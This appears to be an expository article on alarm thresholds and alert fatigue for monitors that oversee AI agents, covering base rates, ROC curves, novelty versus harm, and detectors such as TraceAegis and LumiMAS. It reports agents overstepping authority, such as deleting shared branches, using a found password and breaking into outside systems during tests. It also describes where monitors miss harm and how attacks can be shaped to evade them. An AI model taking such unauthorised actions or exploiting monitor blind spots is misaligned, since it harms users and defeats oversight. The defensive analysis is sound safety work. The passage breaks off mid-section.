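# Alert fatigue and alarm thresholds when monitoring AI agents that must handle unforeseen situations

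## How a monitor turns an agent's actions into alerts

Alert fatigue occurs when people respond to alerts more slowly or less well after seeing many that needed no action. Researchers have studied it mostly among hospital staff who handle bedside alarms and security teams who monitor company networks. It now also affects people who supervise AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a series of actions, such as running commands or sending payments.

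Organisations use agents partly because they can handle situations that nobody planned for. A coding agent working with an unfamiliar build system will try commands that no one listed in advance, which is usually what its user wants. This flexibility makes agents harder to supervise, because many warning systems compare new behaviour with past behaviour or with a list of suspect patterns, and an agent that improvises well will regularly set them off. How often they go off depends on an alarm threshold, and choosing that threshold is most of the difficulty in supervising agents.

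In an ordinary coding session, a developer asks an agent to repair a failing test and then to "clean up old branches", the leftover lines of development in a shared code repository. The agent opens some files, edits one, runs the tests, installs a missing package and runs the tests again. Then it lists the branches on the shared server, builds a pattern that matches the old ones and deletes them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* includes this last step among examples adapted from the company's internal incident log. The developer may have meant only the copies on their own machine, and the deletion is irreversible.

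The whole session is one episode, and each command or edit within it is an action. A monitor scores the agent's actions. It is often a second language model with written instructions for reading the record of the session. In *Back to Basics* (2026), a paper on using weaker models to monitor stronger ones, the monitor is told to give a suspicion score from 0 to 100, where 0 means certainty that nothing warrants suspicion, 50 means complete uncertainty, and 100 means certainty that the agent did something unacceptable. Suppose the package installation scores 15 and the branch deletion scores 85. A threshold of 70 produces one alert, for the deletion. A threshold of 10 adds an alert for the harmless installation, and a threshold of 90 produces no alerts.

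### Before the action, instead of it, or afterwards

An alert's effect depends on where the check is placed. The oldest arrangement in coding agents is the approval prompt, where the agent proposes a command and waits for the developer to accept or refuse it. In the simplest version, every command or file change triggers a prompt, so no score is needed. Users accept nearly all of these prompts.

With automatic blocking, a classifier instead of a person judges each action before it runs. Anthropic made these checks the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans in August 2026, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer route or asks the user, and Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Fixed rules can be added to either manual approval or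 automatic blocking. According to Anthropic's documentation of Claude Code's permission modes, a "deny" rule blocks an action in every mode, whatever a classifier or a user would have decided. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a stricter response in Anthropic's tests of its own models. When a classifier detects an attempt to break out of the test environment, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

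Monitoring can also take place after the episode, using the complete record. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes how AI companies do this for agents that do internal work. Monitors read the transcripts and flag suspicious ones, which human reviewers examine before deciding on a response. This review comes too late to save the branches, but false alarms don't interrupt anyone's work, and the monitor can read the whole transcript before it assigns a score.

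In one such review in 2026, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts after discovering that its models had broken into real outside systems during misconfigured security tests. A first scan looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%. A model then read those 9.2 million and found the four incidents that the company already knew about and no others as severe.

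The same investigation tested several monitors on the three incidents it had studied most closely. New monitors that block actions in real time caught the behaviour reliably. The coding product's classifiers would have blocked two of the three incidents. Monitors that read the agent's written reasoning after the fact missed the worst incident, because that reasoning led them to classify it as an attack on a simulation. Anthropic's explanation suggests that the cause of the miss was what these monitors read rather than how late they ran.

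### The rates and the curve

As a running example, suppose that an organisation's monitor checks 100,000 agent actions a day, of which 20 are harmful. It raises an alert on 80% of the harmful actions and 0.5% of the others.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Harmless actions | about 500 | about 99,480 | 99,980 |
| All actions | about 516 | about 99,484 | 100,000 |

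The base rate is the share of all actions that are harmful, here 20 in 100,000, or 0.02%. The detection rate is the share of harmful actions that raise an alert, 16 of 20, or 80%. The miss rate is the remaining 20%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that raise an alert, 0.5%, or about 500 alerts. Precision is the share of alerts that concern a harmful action, 16 of about 516, or roughly 3%.

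People easily confuse the false-alarm rate, which is 0.5% in the example, with the share of alerts that are false, which is 97%. A vendor who quotes the 0.5% and an analyst who complains about the 97% can both be describing the same monitor correctly.

The example is invented, but its two error rates are realistic. Anthropic measured a false-alarm rate of 0.4% for its blocking classifier on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, and a miss rate of 17% on real actions that had gone beyond what the user authorised. The miss rate is much less certain because it rests on only 52 actions. Harmful actions are typically much scarcer than harmless ones, so companies often measure detection with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to contain harm. GovAI points out that the result is informative only if the synthetic attacks resemble real ones. Comparing a monitor with what people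 notice is no better, because a monitor that flags everything employees flagged may only be matching them on the obvious cases.

Lowering the threshold increases both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, because more harmful actions raise alerts and so do more harmless ones. Plotting the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve starts in the lower left corner, where the threshold is so high that nothing raises an alert, and ends in the upper right corner, where everything does. Raising alerts at random would give the straight diagonal between these corners. A useful monitor's curve bulges above the diagonal towards the upper left, where detection is high and false alarms are few. Changing the threshold moves the operating point along the curve, but getting above the curve requires a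 better monitor or more information for the existing one.

*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) provides real points for such a plot. The study tested four detectors on 216 coding-agent episodes that language models had generated from patterns of known incidents. Half of the episodes contained a violation, such as leaking data or planting a back door, and the other half completed the same kind of task faithfully. A language model acting as judge detected 95.4% of the bad episodes and raised false alarms on 5.6% of the clean ones, which puts it close to the ideal corner. A set of 847 text-matching rules detected 86.1% of the bad episodes but raised false alarms on 77.8% of the clean ones. A detector that enforced 23 categories of constraint detected 24.1% and raised false alarms on 25.0%, which puts it almost on the diagonal, about where random guessing would fall.

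*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) sweeps a single threshold over 125 hand-labelled agent actions and records the misses and false alarms at each setting. The results show, for example, the lowest false-alarm rate at which no dangerous action gets through. But only 42 of the actions are labelled safe, so a single false alarm moves the measured rate by 2.4 percentage points, nearly five times the false-alarm rate in the running example. The sample shows the general shape of the trade-off, but it is too small to measure the very low false-alarm rates at the far left of the curve, where a monitor that checks 100,000 actions a day has to operate.

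Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An area of 1 means the monitor separates the two perfectly, and 0.5 means it does no better than chance. The area can mislead because it averages over thresholds that no operator would use. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested monitors that read a language model's internal activations to predict whether an agent would obey malicious instructions planted in its input. One monitor reached an area of 0.92, but at a threshold fixed in advance for a 5% false-alarm budget, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed.

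### Why most alerts are false

The 3% precision in the running example follows from Bayes' rule, which turns the probability of an alert given harm into the probability of harm given an alert. Write b for the base rate, d for the detection rate and f for the false-alarm rate. An action is harmful and raises an alert with probability d × b. It is harmless and raises an alert with probability f × (1 − b). Precision is the first quantity as a share of the two together:

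precision = (d × b) / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

With b = 0.0002, d = 0.8 and f = 0.005, the numerator is 0.00016 and the denominator is about 0.00516, so the probability that a flagged action is harmful is about 3.1%. The reason is easier to see with odds. Before any alert, the odds of harm are 1 to 4,999. An alert multiplies them by d/f, which is 160, but 160 to 4,999 is still only about 1 to 31. The alert is strong evidence of harm, but harm is so rare to begin with that the flagged action is still very probably harmless.

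Catching all 20 harmful actions would raise precision only from 3.1% to 3.8%. Reducing false alarms can raise it much further. For half of the alerts to be genuine at the same 80% detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.016%, about one thirtieth of its value in the example.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) brought the argument into computer security. The base-rate fallacy is the habit of ignoring how rare a condition is when judging a positive test. If a disease affects one person in 10,000 and a test is right 99% of the time for the sick and the healthy alike, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Axelsson applied this to a small computer installation that produces a million log records a day and has two intrusions a day, each touching about ten records. The base rate is then 2 in 100,000.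 Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alerts to be genuine. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, which would look excellent in most laboratory evaluations, only about 2% of its alerts are genuine.

When Axelsson compared this requirement with published test results, several detectors, including all those that worked by flagging unusual behaviour, missed it by a factor of ten to a thousand. Some detectors that relied on known attack patterns or learned sequences of system calls came close to the target, but Axelsson questioned how well those results would carry over to real use. One of his doubts bears directly on agents. In the largest evaluation, detection fell sharply on attacks the detectors had not met before, while false alarms did not rise. Axelsson suspected this was because the organisers had varied the attacks but not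 the harmless background traffic. Nobody had tested how the detectors would react to new but harmless behaviour.

The argument rested on assumptions, as the paper acknowledges, including two intrusions a day and a security officer who might tolerate half of all alerts being false. No experiments had yet tested that tolerance for intrusion detection, and studies of industrial control rooms suggested that most operators would stop trusting the device well before half its alerts were false. The conclusion has nevertheless held up. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 publications, cites measurements from one large operations centre where only about 0.01% of daily alerts, or one in 10,000, were linked to a true attack, compared with 3% in the running example.

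Felicia and colleagues did the same calculation for agents. They combined the error rates from the 216 episodes with the base rate in a larger test set they built, where 8.1% of episodes contained a violation. For the language-model judge, the share of alerts that would be genuine is 0.954 × 0.081 / (0.954 × 0.081 + 0.056 × 0.919), or about 0.60, which most reviewers would find tolerable. For the text-matching rules, the share was 0.089.

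Those figures depend heavily on the 8.1% base rate. The table below keeps each detector's measured rates but lowers the base rate to the 0.02% used in the running example. The error rates are per episode, not per action, so in the last column 0.02% means that one episode in 5,000 is harmful.

| Detector | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Precision at 8.1% | Precision at 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
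| Language-model judge | 95.4% | 5.6% | 60% | 0.3% |
| Rules first, judge for uncertain cases | 75.9% | 44.4% | 13% | 0.03% |
| Text-matching rules | 86.1% | 77.8% | 9% | 0.02% |
| Constraint categories | 24.1% | 25.0% | 8% | 0.02% |

For the best detector, the share of alerts that are genuine falls from three in five to about one in 300. The bottom two detectors have precision equal to the base rate, so a reviewer would do as well by picking episodes at random. The judge's 5.6% false alarm rate is a rough figure because it comes from six false alarms among 108 clean episodes. Even zero false alarms would have been compatible with a true rate of nearly 3%.

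The right base rate depends on what counts as harm. Felicia and colleagues chose 8.1% as a cautious figure compared with the failure rates in other agent benchmarks, but those benchmarks put agents in situations where failure is likely. By contrast, the four incidents in Anthropic's search came from seven runs among 481 million transcripts, or about one in 69 million. An organisation that wants alerts for every unauthorised deletion will have a far higher base rate than one that looks only for break-ins, and it can tolerate a higher false-alarm rate.

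A low base rate also changes how one should read a monitor's scores. The instructions in *Back to Basics* suggest treating the suspicion score as the probability that the agent behaved inappropriately, with a score of 50 when the monitor has no evidence either way. In the running example, a monitor with no evidence about an action should put the probability at 0.02%, the share of actions that are harmful. Until someone has checked the scores against outcomes, it is safer to treat them only as a ranking, in which an action scored 85 is more suspicious than one scored 15.

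By contrast, only 4 of the 99,484 actions in the example that raise no alert are harmful. The monitor accounts for little of this low rate, because 99.98% of all the actions were harmless to begin with.

### From single actions to whole episodes

Gao points out that researchers usually test a monitor on separate rows of data, while the operator deals with the false alarms that build up over a whole task. If each harmless action has a probability p of raising a false alarm, and the actions are independent, then n actions all pass without an alarm with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one false alarm during the task is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At a rate of 5% per action, this is 22.6% over five actions, 40.1% over ten and 64.2% over twenty.

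The 0.5% rate in the running example produces fewer false alarms, but agents now work through long sessions. The chance of at least one false alarm is about 5% over 10 actions, 22% over 50, 39% over 100 and 63% over 200, so the monitor will interrupt most 200-action sessions at least once, even if every action is harmless. Longer sessions also raise the risk of a false alarm when a monitor reads a finished transcript and gives it a single score. *Back to Basics* has the monitor score a transcript on the clearest evidence of malicious action, however much innocent work surrounds it. That is sensible, since one malicious action is enough to do the damage, but every additional harmless action is another opportunity for a mistaken high score.

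Harmful episodes also contain harmless actions, so a monitor can seem more accurate than it is. Suppose an agent does ordinary work for ten steps and then leaks a password. If the evaluator only checks whether the monitor flagged the episode, a false alarm at step four counts as a detection even if the monitor misses the leak. Felicia and colleagues found that their text-matching rules flagged 86.1% of the bad episodes, but on average the rules fired five steps before the violation began. Only 23% of those detections came within the three steps after the violation started, about as many as random timing would have produced, compared with 89% for the language-model judge.

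Independence is a strong assumption. When actions are correlated, the chance of a false alarm in the episode can only be bounded between p and the smaller of n × p and 1, as Gao notes. If the 100,000 daily actions of the running example are split into 2,000 episodes of fifty actions each, independent false alarms would affect about 440 episodes. The number would be 10 if the monitor flagged either every action in an episode or none, and 500 if no episode had more than one false alarm. Correlation changes how false alarms are spread across episodes, but the daily total is about 500 in every case.

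False alarms probably cluster in practice. An agent working with an unfamiliar tool will issue the same odd-looking command many times in one session, and a monitor that misclassifies it once is likely to do so again. Clustering can make a reviewer's job easier, since fifty alerts with one explanation take less effort than fifty with different explanations. But it is worse for the person whose task sets off the alerts. Anthropic's rule returns a session to manual approval after three blocks in a row. If false alarms were independent and occurred at a rate of 0.5%, any given run of three actions would trigger the rule about once in eight million times. Correlated false alarms can trigger it in a few minutes, and they will tend to do so when the agent is doing something legitimate that the monitor has rarely encountered.

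The same reasoning applies to detection. If an agent takes three harmful actions and the monitor has an independent 80% chance of catching each, it would catch at least one 99% of the time. But if the monitor misses the first because it misclassifies the action as authorised by the user, it will probably miss the other two for the same reason, and the detection rate for the episode will stay close to 80%.

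## Novel, anomalous and harmful actions

People easily confuse three properties that determine whether a monitor should treat unfamiliar behaviour as suspicious. An action is novel if the baseline (the record or model of past behaviour) contains nothing like it, and anomalous if it is improbable under the baseline. It is harmful if it does damage that the people responsible for the agent would not accept, or if it goes beyond what they authorised. A program can compute novelty and anomaly from logs because both compare the action with past behaviour, but harm depends on what people want and permit, which logs only partly record.

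Researchers use these words loosely. *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection* (2025) notes that anomaly detection is also called novelty detection, and that the definition of an anomaly varies fundamentally between fields. *Anomaly Detection* (Dietterich, Fern and colleagues, 2016) defines anomalies as data points that come from a different process than the ordinary ones. This definition is closer to what an operator cares about than improbability is, since an agent obeying an attacker's instructions is following a different process from one obeying its user. But a monitor usually has only the action to go on, so in practice it judges how improbable the action is.

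*Challenging the Anomaly Detection Paradigm* (Gates and Taylor, 2006) adopts a finer division from the security researchers Maxion and Tan. The first case is an item that has never appeared before, such as a tool the agent has never called. The second is a new sequence of familiar items. The third is a sequence that has occurred before, but less often than some chosen limit, such as 5% of the time. The first two cases are novel, while the third is anomalous but not novel.

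### Four cases

A purchasing agent finds that its usual supplier's ordering system is down, so it places an order within its spending limit with a supplier the company has never used. The action is novel and anomalous, but it is the kind of action the company wanted the agent to take.

Another agent, asked to repair a failing service, finds a database password in an old configuration file and uses it to finish the job. It is trying to help, and the repair may work, but nobody gave it access to that database. If the log records only a successful login, the action looks like hundreds of others, but it stands out if the log also records where the password came from.

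A third agent runs the delete command it uses every day to clear temporary files, but this time the path points to customer records, so a routine command does serious harm.

The fourth agent replaces a set of encryption keys, as it does once a year. This may be one action in several million, so it is highly improbable, but it is not novel because the record includes last year's replacement. If the baseline covers only the past 90 days, however, it counts as novel.

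| Action | Novel | Anomalous | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order through an unused supplier | Yes | Yes | No |
| Use of a password the agent found | Depends on the log | Depends on the log | Yes, because unauthorised |
| Routine delete command, wrong target | No | Barely | Yes |
| Yearly key rotation | No, if the baseline is long enough | Yes | No |

A monitor that flags anomalies would raise alerts for the supplier order and the key rotation, which are harmless, and would probably miss the deletion. The four cases show that none of the three properties guarantees another, with the partial exception that a novel action will normally be anomalous too if the monitor records the feature that makes it new. Because the cases are invented, they cannot show how often each pattern occurs.

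### Novelty in open-world learning

Research on open-world learning, the study of how AI systems cope with conditions missing from their training, has built a similar separation into its definitions. Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, start with a record E of all the states of the world that an agent has experienced. They add a function D, which measures how dissimilar two states are for the purposes of a task, and a threshold δ. A new state w is novel if even the most similar state in the record is too different from it:

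minimum of D(e, w) over all e in E > δ

Regret measures the effect on the task separately from novelty. It is the loss from the agent's action minus the loss the best action would have caused. A state can therefore be very novel and cause no regret.

Their example is CartPole, a simulated task in which a program pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. They took a controller tuned to one simulated world and ran it in others without letting it adapt. When they changed the strength of each push, the controller's predictions became wrong, but over a wide range it balanced the pole as well as before. When they added a steady sideways force, both its predictions and its performance got worse. A detector that monitored only prediction errors would have flagged both changes, even when the change in push strength did not affect performance.

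The framework describes an agent that encounters novelty in its surroundings, but it applies equally well to a monitor that encounters novelty in an agent's actions. Boult and colleagues call a novelty "managed" when it is real but has little effect on performance, as with the supplier order. Imperceptible novelty is a real change that does not appear in the observer's data, such as the found password when the log records only logins. Faux novelty looks new although nothing in the world has changed. A monitor could encounter it when a software update alters the format of its logs.

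The definition leaves people to choose D and δ. They have to decide whether an order from a supplier the agent hasn't used before is a new kind of action or just another purchase, and the answer changes how much novelty the monitor reports. They also have to choose whose experience counts. *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments* (2023) distinguishes novelty relative to an agent's experience from novelty as a difference between two environments, regardless of anyone's experience. If an agent's training data describes thousands of key rotations but its monitor's baseline contains none, the monitor will flag an action that is familiar to the agent.

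We should expect capable agents to produce novel actions regularly. Langley (2019), in *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents*, calls for agents that can respond to changes their designers did not foresee. In one example, an underwater vehicle built for coastal work near the surface enters a region with strong currents, unfamiliar kelp and volcanic vents. In Langley's proposed design, one component pursues the task, and a second compares observations with expectations to detect anomalies in the environment and in the agent's own behaviour. A third diagnoses the cause, and a fourth corrects the faulty knowledge.

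In this design, the vehicle adapts when it detects an anomaly. Once it has corrected its model of the currents, it will steer differently because the correction worked. An outside monitor whose baseline comes from coastal missions would flag the new steering as an anomaly.

### The argument from rarity

The argument for flagging anomalies is that harmful actions are rare, so a monitor should send rare actions for review.

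Gates and Taylor trace anomaly detection in computer security to a 1987 paper by Dorothy Denning, who proposed that "security violations could be detected from abnormal patterns of system usage". They found that later work combined three assumptions: attacks are anomalous, attacks are rare, and anomalous activity is malicious. The third is the converse of the first, and neither implies the other.

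The premise that harmful actions are rare is usually true. In the running example, they make up 20 of 100,000 daily actions. But an individual harmful action can still look ordinary. Mistaken deletions are rare, for example, but they have the same form as correct deletions, which are common. Attackers can also make their actions look ordinary on purpose. Gates and Taylor cite experiments in which Tan and colleagues located a detector's blind spots and then modified attacks to fall within them.

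For agents, the argument fails because it assumes that rare actions deserve review. They do only if a reasonable share of them are harmful, and that share depends on how much legitimate behaviour is also rare. A server that runs the same ten programs every night does almost nothing unusual for legitimate reasons, so an eleventh program is worth investigating. Gates and Taylor accept that Denning's assumption may have held in 1987, when the concern was intrusion into a single system, but argue that it broke down on networks, where legitimate traffic varies enormously. Agents used for their ability to improvise have the same problem, because their legitimate behaviour also varies.

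Suppose that 10% of the harmless actions in the running example are novel, and that all 20 harmful actions are novel too. A reviewer who examined every novel action would read 10,018 actions to find the 20 harmful ones, or about one in 500. Novelty multiplies the odds of harm by ten here, which makes it useful as one signal among several for ranking alerts, but it is far too weak to justify an alert by itself. The assumption that every harmful action is novel is also generous to novelty as a signal. If only two of the 20 were novel, the same proportion as among harmless actions, novelty would be no evidence of harm.

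The best argument for anomaly detection is that unknown kinds of harm have no examples to learn from. A signature-based system compares activity with known attack patterns, and Gates and Taylor point out that an attack has to exist before anyone can write a signature for it. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) argue similarly in *TraceAegis* that writing comprehensive rules for agents takes a great deal of manual work and still leaves gaps. An organisation that gives an agent a new job will soon have thousands of records of normal work and perhaps no records of harm, so it models normal work.

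This defence shows that monitors must sometimes work without examples of harm. But anomaly detection helps only if new kinds of harm are improbable under the baseline and most harmless actions are not. The second condition is doubtful for agents that improvise. When examples of harm are missing, monitors can also use the agent's instructions and permissions, which exist before anything has gone wrong, as well as its past behaviour.

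### What an anomaly score leaves out

Statistics gives a precise account of the problem. Write p(a | harmful) for the probability of seeing action a among harmful actions, and p(a | legitimate) for its probability among legitimate ones. According to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about statistical tests, the best way to rank actions is by the likelihood ratio:

p(a | harmful) / p(a | legitimate)

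"Best" means that no other test with the same information detects more harm at the same false-alarm rate. An anomaly score uses only the denominator of the ratio, ranking actions by 1 / p(a | legitimate). This ranking matches the one from the full ratio if harm is equally likely to take any form, so that p(a | harmful) is the same for every action. Real harm is more concentrated, and tends to involve deleting things, using credentials, moving money or sending data out.

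The next table compares two actions using invented probabilities.

| Action | Probability if legitimate | Probability if harmful | Anomaly score | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order through an unused supplier | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 0.1 |
| Deletion outside the project folder | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 1,000 | 100 |

The order is 100 times more suspicious than the deletion when judged by anomaly score, but 1,000 times less suspicious when judged by likelihood ratio. Starting from the running example's odds of 1 to 4,999, the odds of harm are about 1 to 50 for the deletion and about 1 to 50,000 for the order. The order is extremely unusual, but its unusual form is evidence that it is harmless.

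Irrelevant details also distort anomaly scores. If an agent saves its work in a file with a randomly generated name, the full command has almost certainly never occurred before, so its probability under the baseline is tiny. But the name is just as improbable in a harmful command, so it cancels out of the likelihood ratio. A monitor that scores anomalies has to discard such details beforehand, so its designers have to know which details are irrelevant.

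A rough estimate of p(a | harmful) can be better than assuming that all forms of harm are equally likely, even though nobody knows the true value for kinds of harm that have not yet occurred, which is also the argument made for anomaly detection. For example, developers who have never seen their agent leak data still know that a leak must send data somewhere, so they can give outgoing transfers more weight than changes to the colour of a web page.

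### How novel work changes the false-alarm rate

The cost of treating novelty as suspicious depends on how much of it there is. Let q be the share of harmless actions that are novel. If the monitor raises false alarms at one rate on familiar actions and at another on novel ones, its overall false-alarm rate is the weighted average:

f = (1 − q) × f(familiar) + q × f(novel)

In the running example, 0.5% of all harmless actions raised alerts. If that rate holds for familiar actions, but 10% of harmless actions are novel and 5% of those raise alerts, the overall rate is 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 5%, or 0.95%. Daily false alerts rise from about 500 to about 950, and novel actions cause more than half of them. Precision falls from 3.1% to 1.7% even if the monitor still catches 16 of the 20 harmful actions.

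| Share of harmless actions that are novel | False alerts a day if 5% of novel actions raise one | False alerts a day if 50% do |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 545 | about 995 |
| 10% | about 950 | about 5,450 |
| 30% | about 1,850 | about 15,350 |

Improving the monitor on familiar actions has limited value once novel actions cause most of the false alerts. In the 10% case with a 5% alert rate, a monitor that never raised a false alarm on a familiar action would still produce about 500 false alerts a day. A test on familiar actions alone would miss this problem, because it would measure a false alert rate of 0.5% whatever the value of q.

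### What anomaly detectors for agents learn

TraceAegis learns normal behaviour from the sequence of an agent's tool calls, which a network gateway records. Liu and colleagues tested it on an agent that directs patients to hospital departments and on one that submits purchase requests for a car manufacturer. The system works out from past sequences which tools depend on which others, and splits each sequence into short units. When the agent refers a patient with ankle pain and psychological distress to both orthopaedics and psychiatry, TraceAegis treats each referral as a separate unit. A language model then summarises similar units into rules, for example that knee or arm pain leads to an orthopaedic referral. A new sequence passes only if all its units have occurred before and satisfy the rules for them.

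TraceAegis's best F1 scores were 0.965 for the clinic agent and 0.936 for the purchasing agent. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, and a perfect detector scores 1. The published precision, detection and accuracy figures imply about 10 false alarms on 300 harmless clinic sequences (3.3%) and about 18 on 300 harmless purchasing sequences (6%). TraceAegis also detected 132 of 140 altered sequences that a technology company's red team (staff who simulate attacks) produced with an internal agent.

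The test data contain harmless sequences from normal tasks, sequences that are "unseen and malicious", and sequences that are "seen but abnormal", but have no category for sequences that are unseen and legitimate. TraceAegis can tolerate some novelty because it splits sequences into units, so a patient with an unusual pair of complaints produces a new sequence made of familiar parts. But Liu and colleagues define a structurally normal sequence as one that matches previously observed patterns, so any new unit counts as abnormal. If the purchasing agent had to use a new tool to reach an alternative supplier, TraceAegis would flag it. The 3.3% and 6% are therefore estimates of f(familiar), and the experiment does not estimate f(novel).

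TraceAegis can catch some harm that takes a familiar form. In the "seen but abnormal" sequences, the steps occur in a known order but do not fit together, as when a patient with back pain is referred to psychiatry. With the models that gave its best results, TraceAegis caught 148 of 150 of these sequences for the clinic and 130 of 150 for purchasing. This works because the correct department for a given symptom stays the same. The same approach would probably do less well on the deletion of customer records, because the correct target of a delete command changes from task to task.

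*LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi et al., 2025) uses autoencoders to monitor groups of agents that work together. These neural networks compress their input and then try to reconstruct it. An autoencoder trained on normal runs reconstructs similar runs well and unfamiliar ones poorly, so its reconstruction error serves as an anomaly score. One autoencoder receives measurements such as running time, number of tools used and amount of text processed. Another receives numerical representations of what the agents wrote, and a third combines the two.

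The researchers simulated more than 2,000 harmless runs of each application and tested the detectors on 200 runs, half of which contained a failure such as an injected instruction, poisoned data or an invented answer. On average across seven kinds of failure, the combined detector caught 76.8% of the failures and raised false alarms on 26.7% of the harmless runs, with the false-alarm rate ranging from 6% to 65% depending on the application. The researchers trained the autoencoders without examples of harm, but they set the threshold by choosing the value with the best F1 score on a separate set of runs that included labelled failures. This weakens the claim that anomaly detection doesn't need such examples.

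LumiMAS, unlike TraceAegis, directly measures how a detector reacts to harmless novelty. After training the detector on a trip-planning application, Solomon and colleagues gave the application's agents one more tool, for checking the weather. The false-alarm rate rose from 25% to 89%. The detection rate also rose, from 95% to 100%, but a detector that flags 89% of harmless runs is unlikely to miss much. Rewording one agent's description without changing its meaning raised the false-alarm rate only to 27%.

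This is one tool in one application, so the size of the jump may differ in other systems. But the change is realistic, because developers often add tools to agents. At rates of 25% on familiar runs and 89% on novel ones, an organisation where 10% of harmless runs were novel would have an overall rate of about 31%.

Solomon and colleagues recommend retraining after such a change, which takes about five minutes on a graphics processor. But retraining requires normal runs with the new tool, and once those exist the tool is no longer novel, so retraining suits planned updates better than unexpected outages. The researchers also had a language model read the flagged logs and label some of them benign. This reduced the false-alarm rate by about 60% on average, but the model often mislabeled deliberate attacks as the agents' ordinary errors.

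Other test sets have similar limits. *TrajAD* (2026) reports a lack of data that contrast normal and anomalous agent behaviour, and creates anomalous examples by altering gold-standard sequences of actions. These examples can show whether a detector notices a damaged sequence, but are less suited to showing whether it tolerates a sound but unfamiliar one. Axelsson suspected the same weakness in early intrusion-detection tests. Gates and Taylor argued that researchers too readily accepted false-alarm rates above 1%. Both TraceAegis and LumiMAS exceed 1% even on familiar behaviour.

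*Trajectory Guard* (2026) goes somewhat beyond comparison with past behavior. It found in tests that standard anomaly detection on numerical representations of an agent's plans was inadequate because it missed the context that makes a plan valid. The proposed model learns both what well-formed plans look like and whether a plan suits its task, so in principle an unusual plan can score well if its task is also unusual. But a plan can suit its task and still exceed the agent's authority, as the use of the found password did.

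### Judging an action by authorisation and consequence

A monitor can instead check whether someone authorised the action and how much damage it would do if mistaken. Neither check depends on how often the agent has done the same thing before. The supplier order passes if the agent may choose suppliers and someone can still cancel the order. Using the found password fails, however ordinary the login looks. The delete command fails because customer records are not the temporary files the agent had permission to remove, and the loss may be permanent. The yearly key rotation passes because a standing procedure requires it.

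This approach also leaves each organisation to define harm for itself, as it should. Gates and Taylor decline to give a general definition of malicious activity, and hold that any definition must come from a site's own security policies. They observe that a military site might treat all peer-to-peer file sharing as malicious, while a university might consider it normal. The same applies to agents. One company may let its purchasing agent use any supplier for orders below a certain value, while another restricts it to an approved list. A small order from a new, unlisted supplier would be equally novel at both companies, but authorised only at the first.

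The main difficulty is that instructions rarely cover new cases. Suppose the purchasing agent is told to keep the factory stocked with parts and stay within budget. These instructions were written before the outage and do not mention suppliers the factory has not used. A monitor that allows everything the instructions do not forbid would let the order through, but it would also let the agent use a password it happened to find. If the monitor instead blocks everything the instructions do not explicitly allow, it stops both actions, and the agent loses the flexibility that was the reason for using it.

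A useful monitor has to infer what the people in charge would have wanted. The agent has already made the same judgement, and the monitor may make the same mistake, particularly if both rely on similar language models. Detailed permissions help, and Claude Code's classifier considers what the user has authorised, but no list of permissions can cover situations that nobody has imagined.

Consequences can also be hard to judge. Boult and colleagues note that the risk of an unknown item cannot be known until the item becomes known, so they calculate regret only after the agent has acted. Human reviewers also disagree about how risky an action is. However, a monitor can often establish in advance whether an unfamiliar action is reversible, how much money it commits, which systems it touches and whether data leave the organisation. These facts limit how bad the outcome can be, even when nobody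 knows how likely a bad one is.

Novelty is still informative under this approach because the people who wrote the instructions probably did not have a novel action in mind, so the monitor's judgement about whether they would approve is less reliable than usual. This reason is different from the argument from rarity. How much the lower reliability matters depends on the stakes. The agent can place the supplier order and notify the buyer if the company can cancel it the next morning, but it should ask first if the order commits the company to a year of purchases.

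## What alert fatigue is and what laboratory experiments show

A reviewer has alert fatigue when they respond to alerts more slowly or less well than before because they have seen many alerts that needed no action. A reviewer who resents the alerts but still examines each one properly does not have alert fatigue, and neither does one who was careless from the first day.

Clinical researchers have studied alert fatigue the longest, but they have no agreed formal definition. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* (Michels, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 32 publications and found that many described it only loosely. The review proposes a working definition that combines repeated exposure to alarms, sensory overload, emotional strain and reduced responsiveness. Of the 27 measures it counted, 16 were questionnaires or scales, which record what staff say about alarms rather than how they respond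 to them. Only two of the publications were laboratory studies.

Most of the useful laboratory evidence therefore comes from research on five related problems. One of them, the cry-wolf effect, overlaps with alert fatigue and is probably one of its causes. The other four can make a reviewer miss harm even without fatigue from false alerts.

| Problem | Cause | When responses should recover |
|---|---|---|
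| Vigilance decrement | A long, unbroken watch | After a break |
| Low-prevalence effect | Very few items are harmful | When harmful items become more common |
| Cry-wolf effect | Past alerts were mostly false | When alerts become more reliable |
| Over-reliance | The monitor is usually right | When the reviewer notices its mistakes |
| Overload | Too much work for the time available | When the workload falls |

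### Long watches and rare targets

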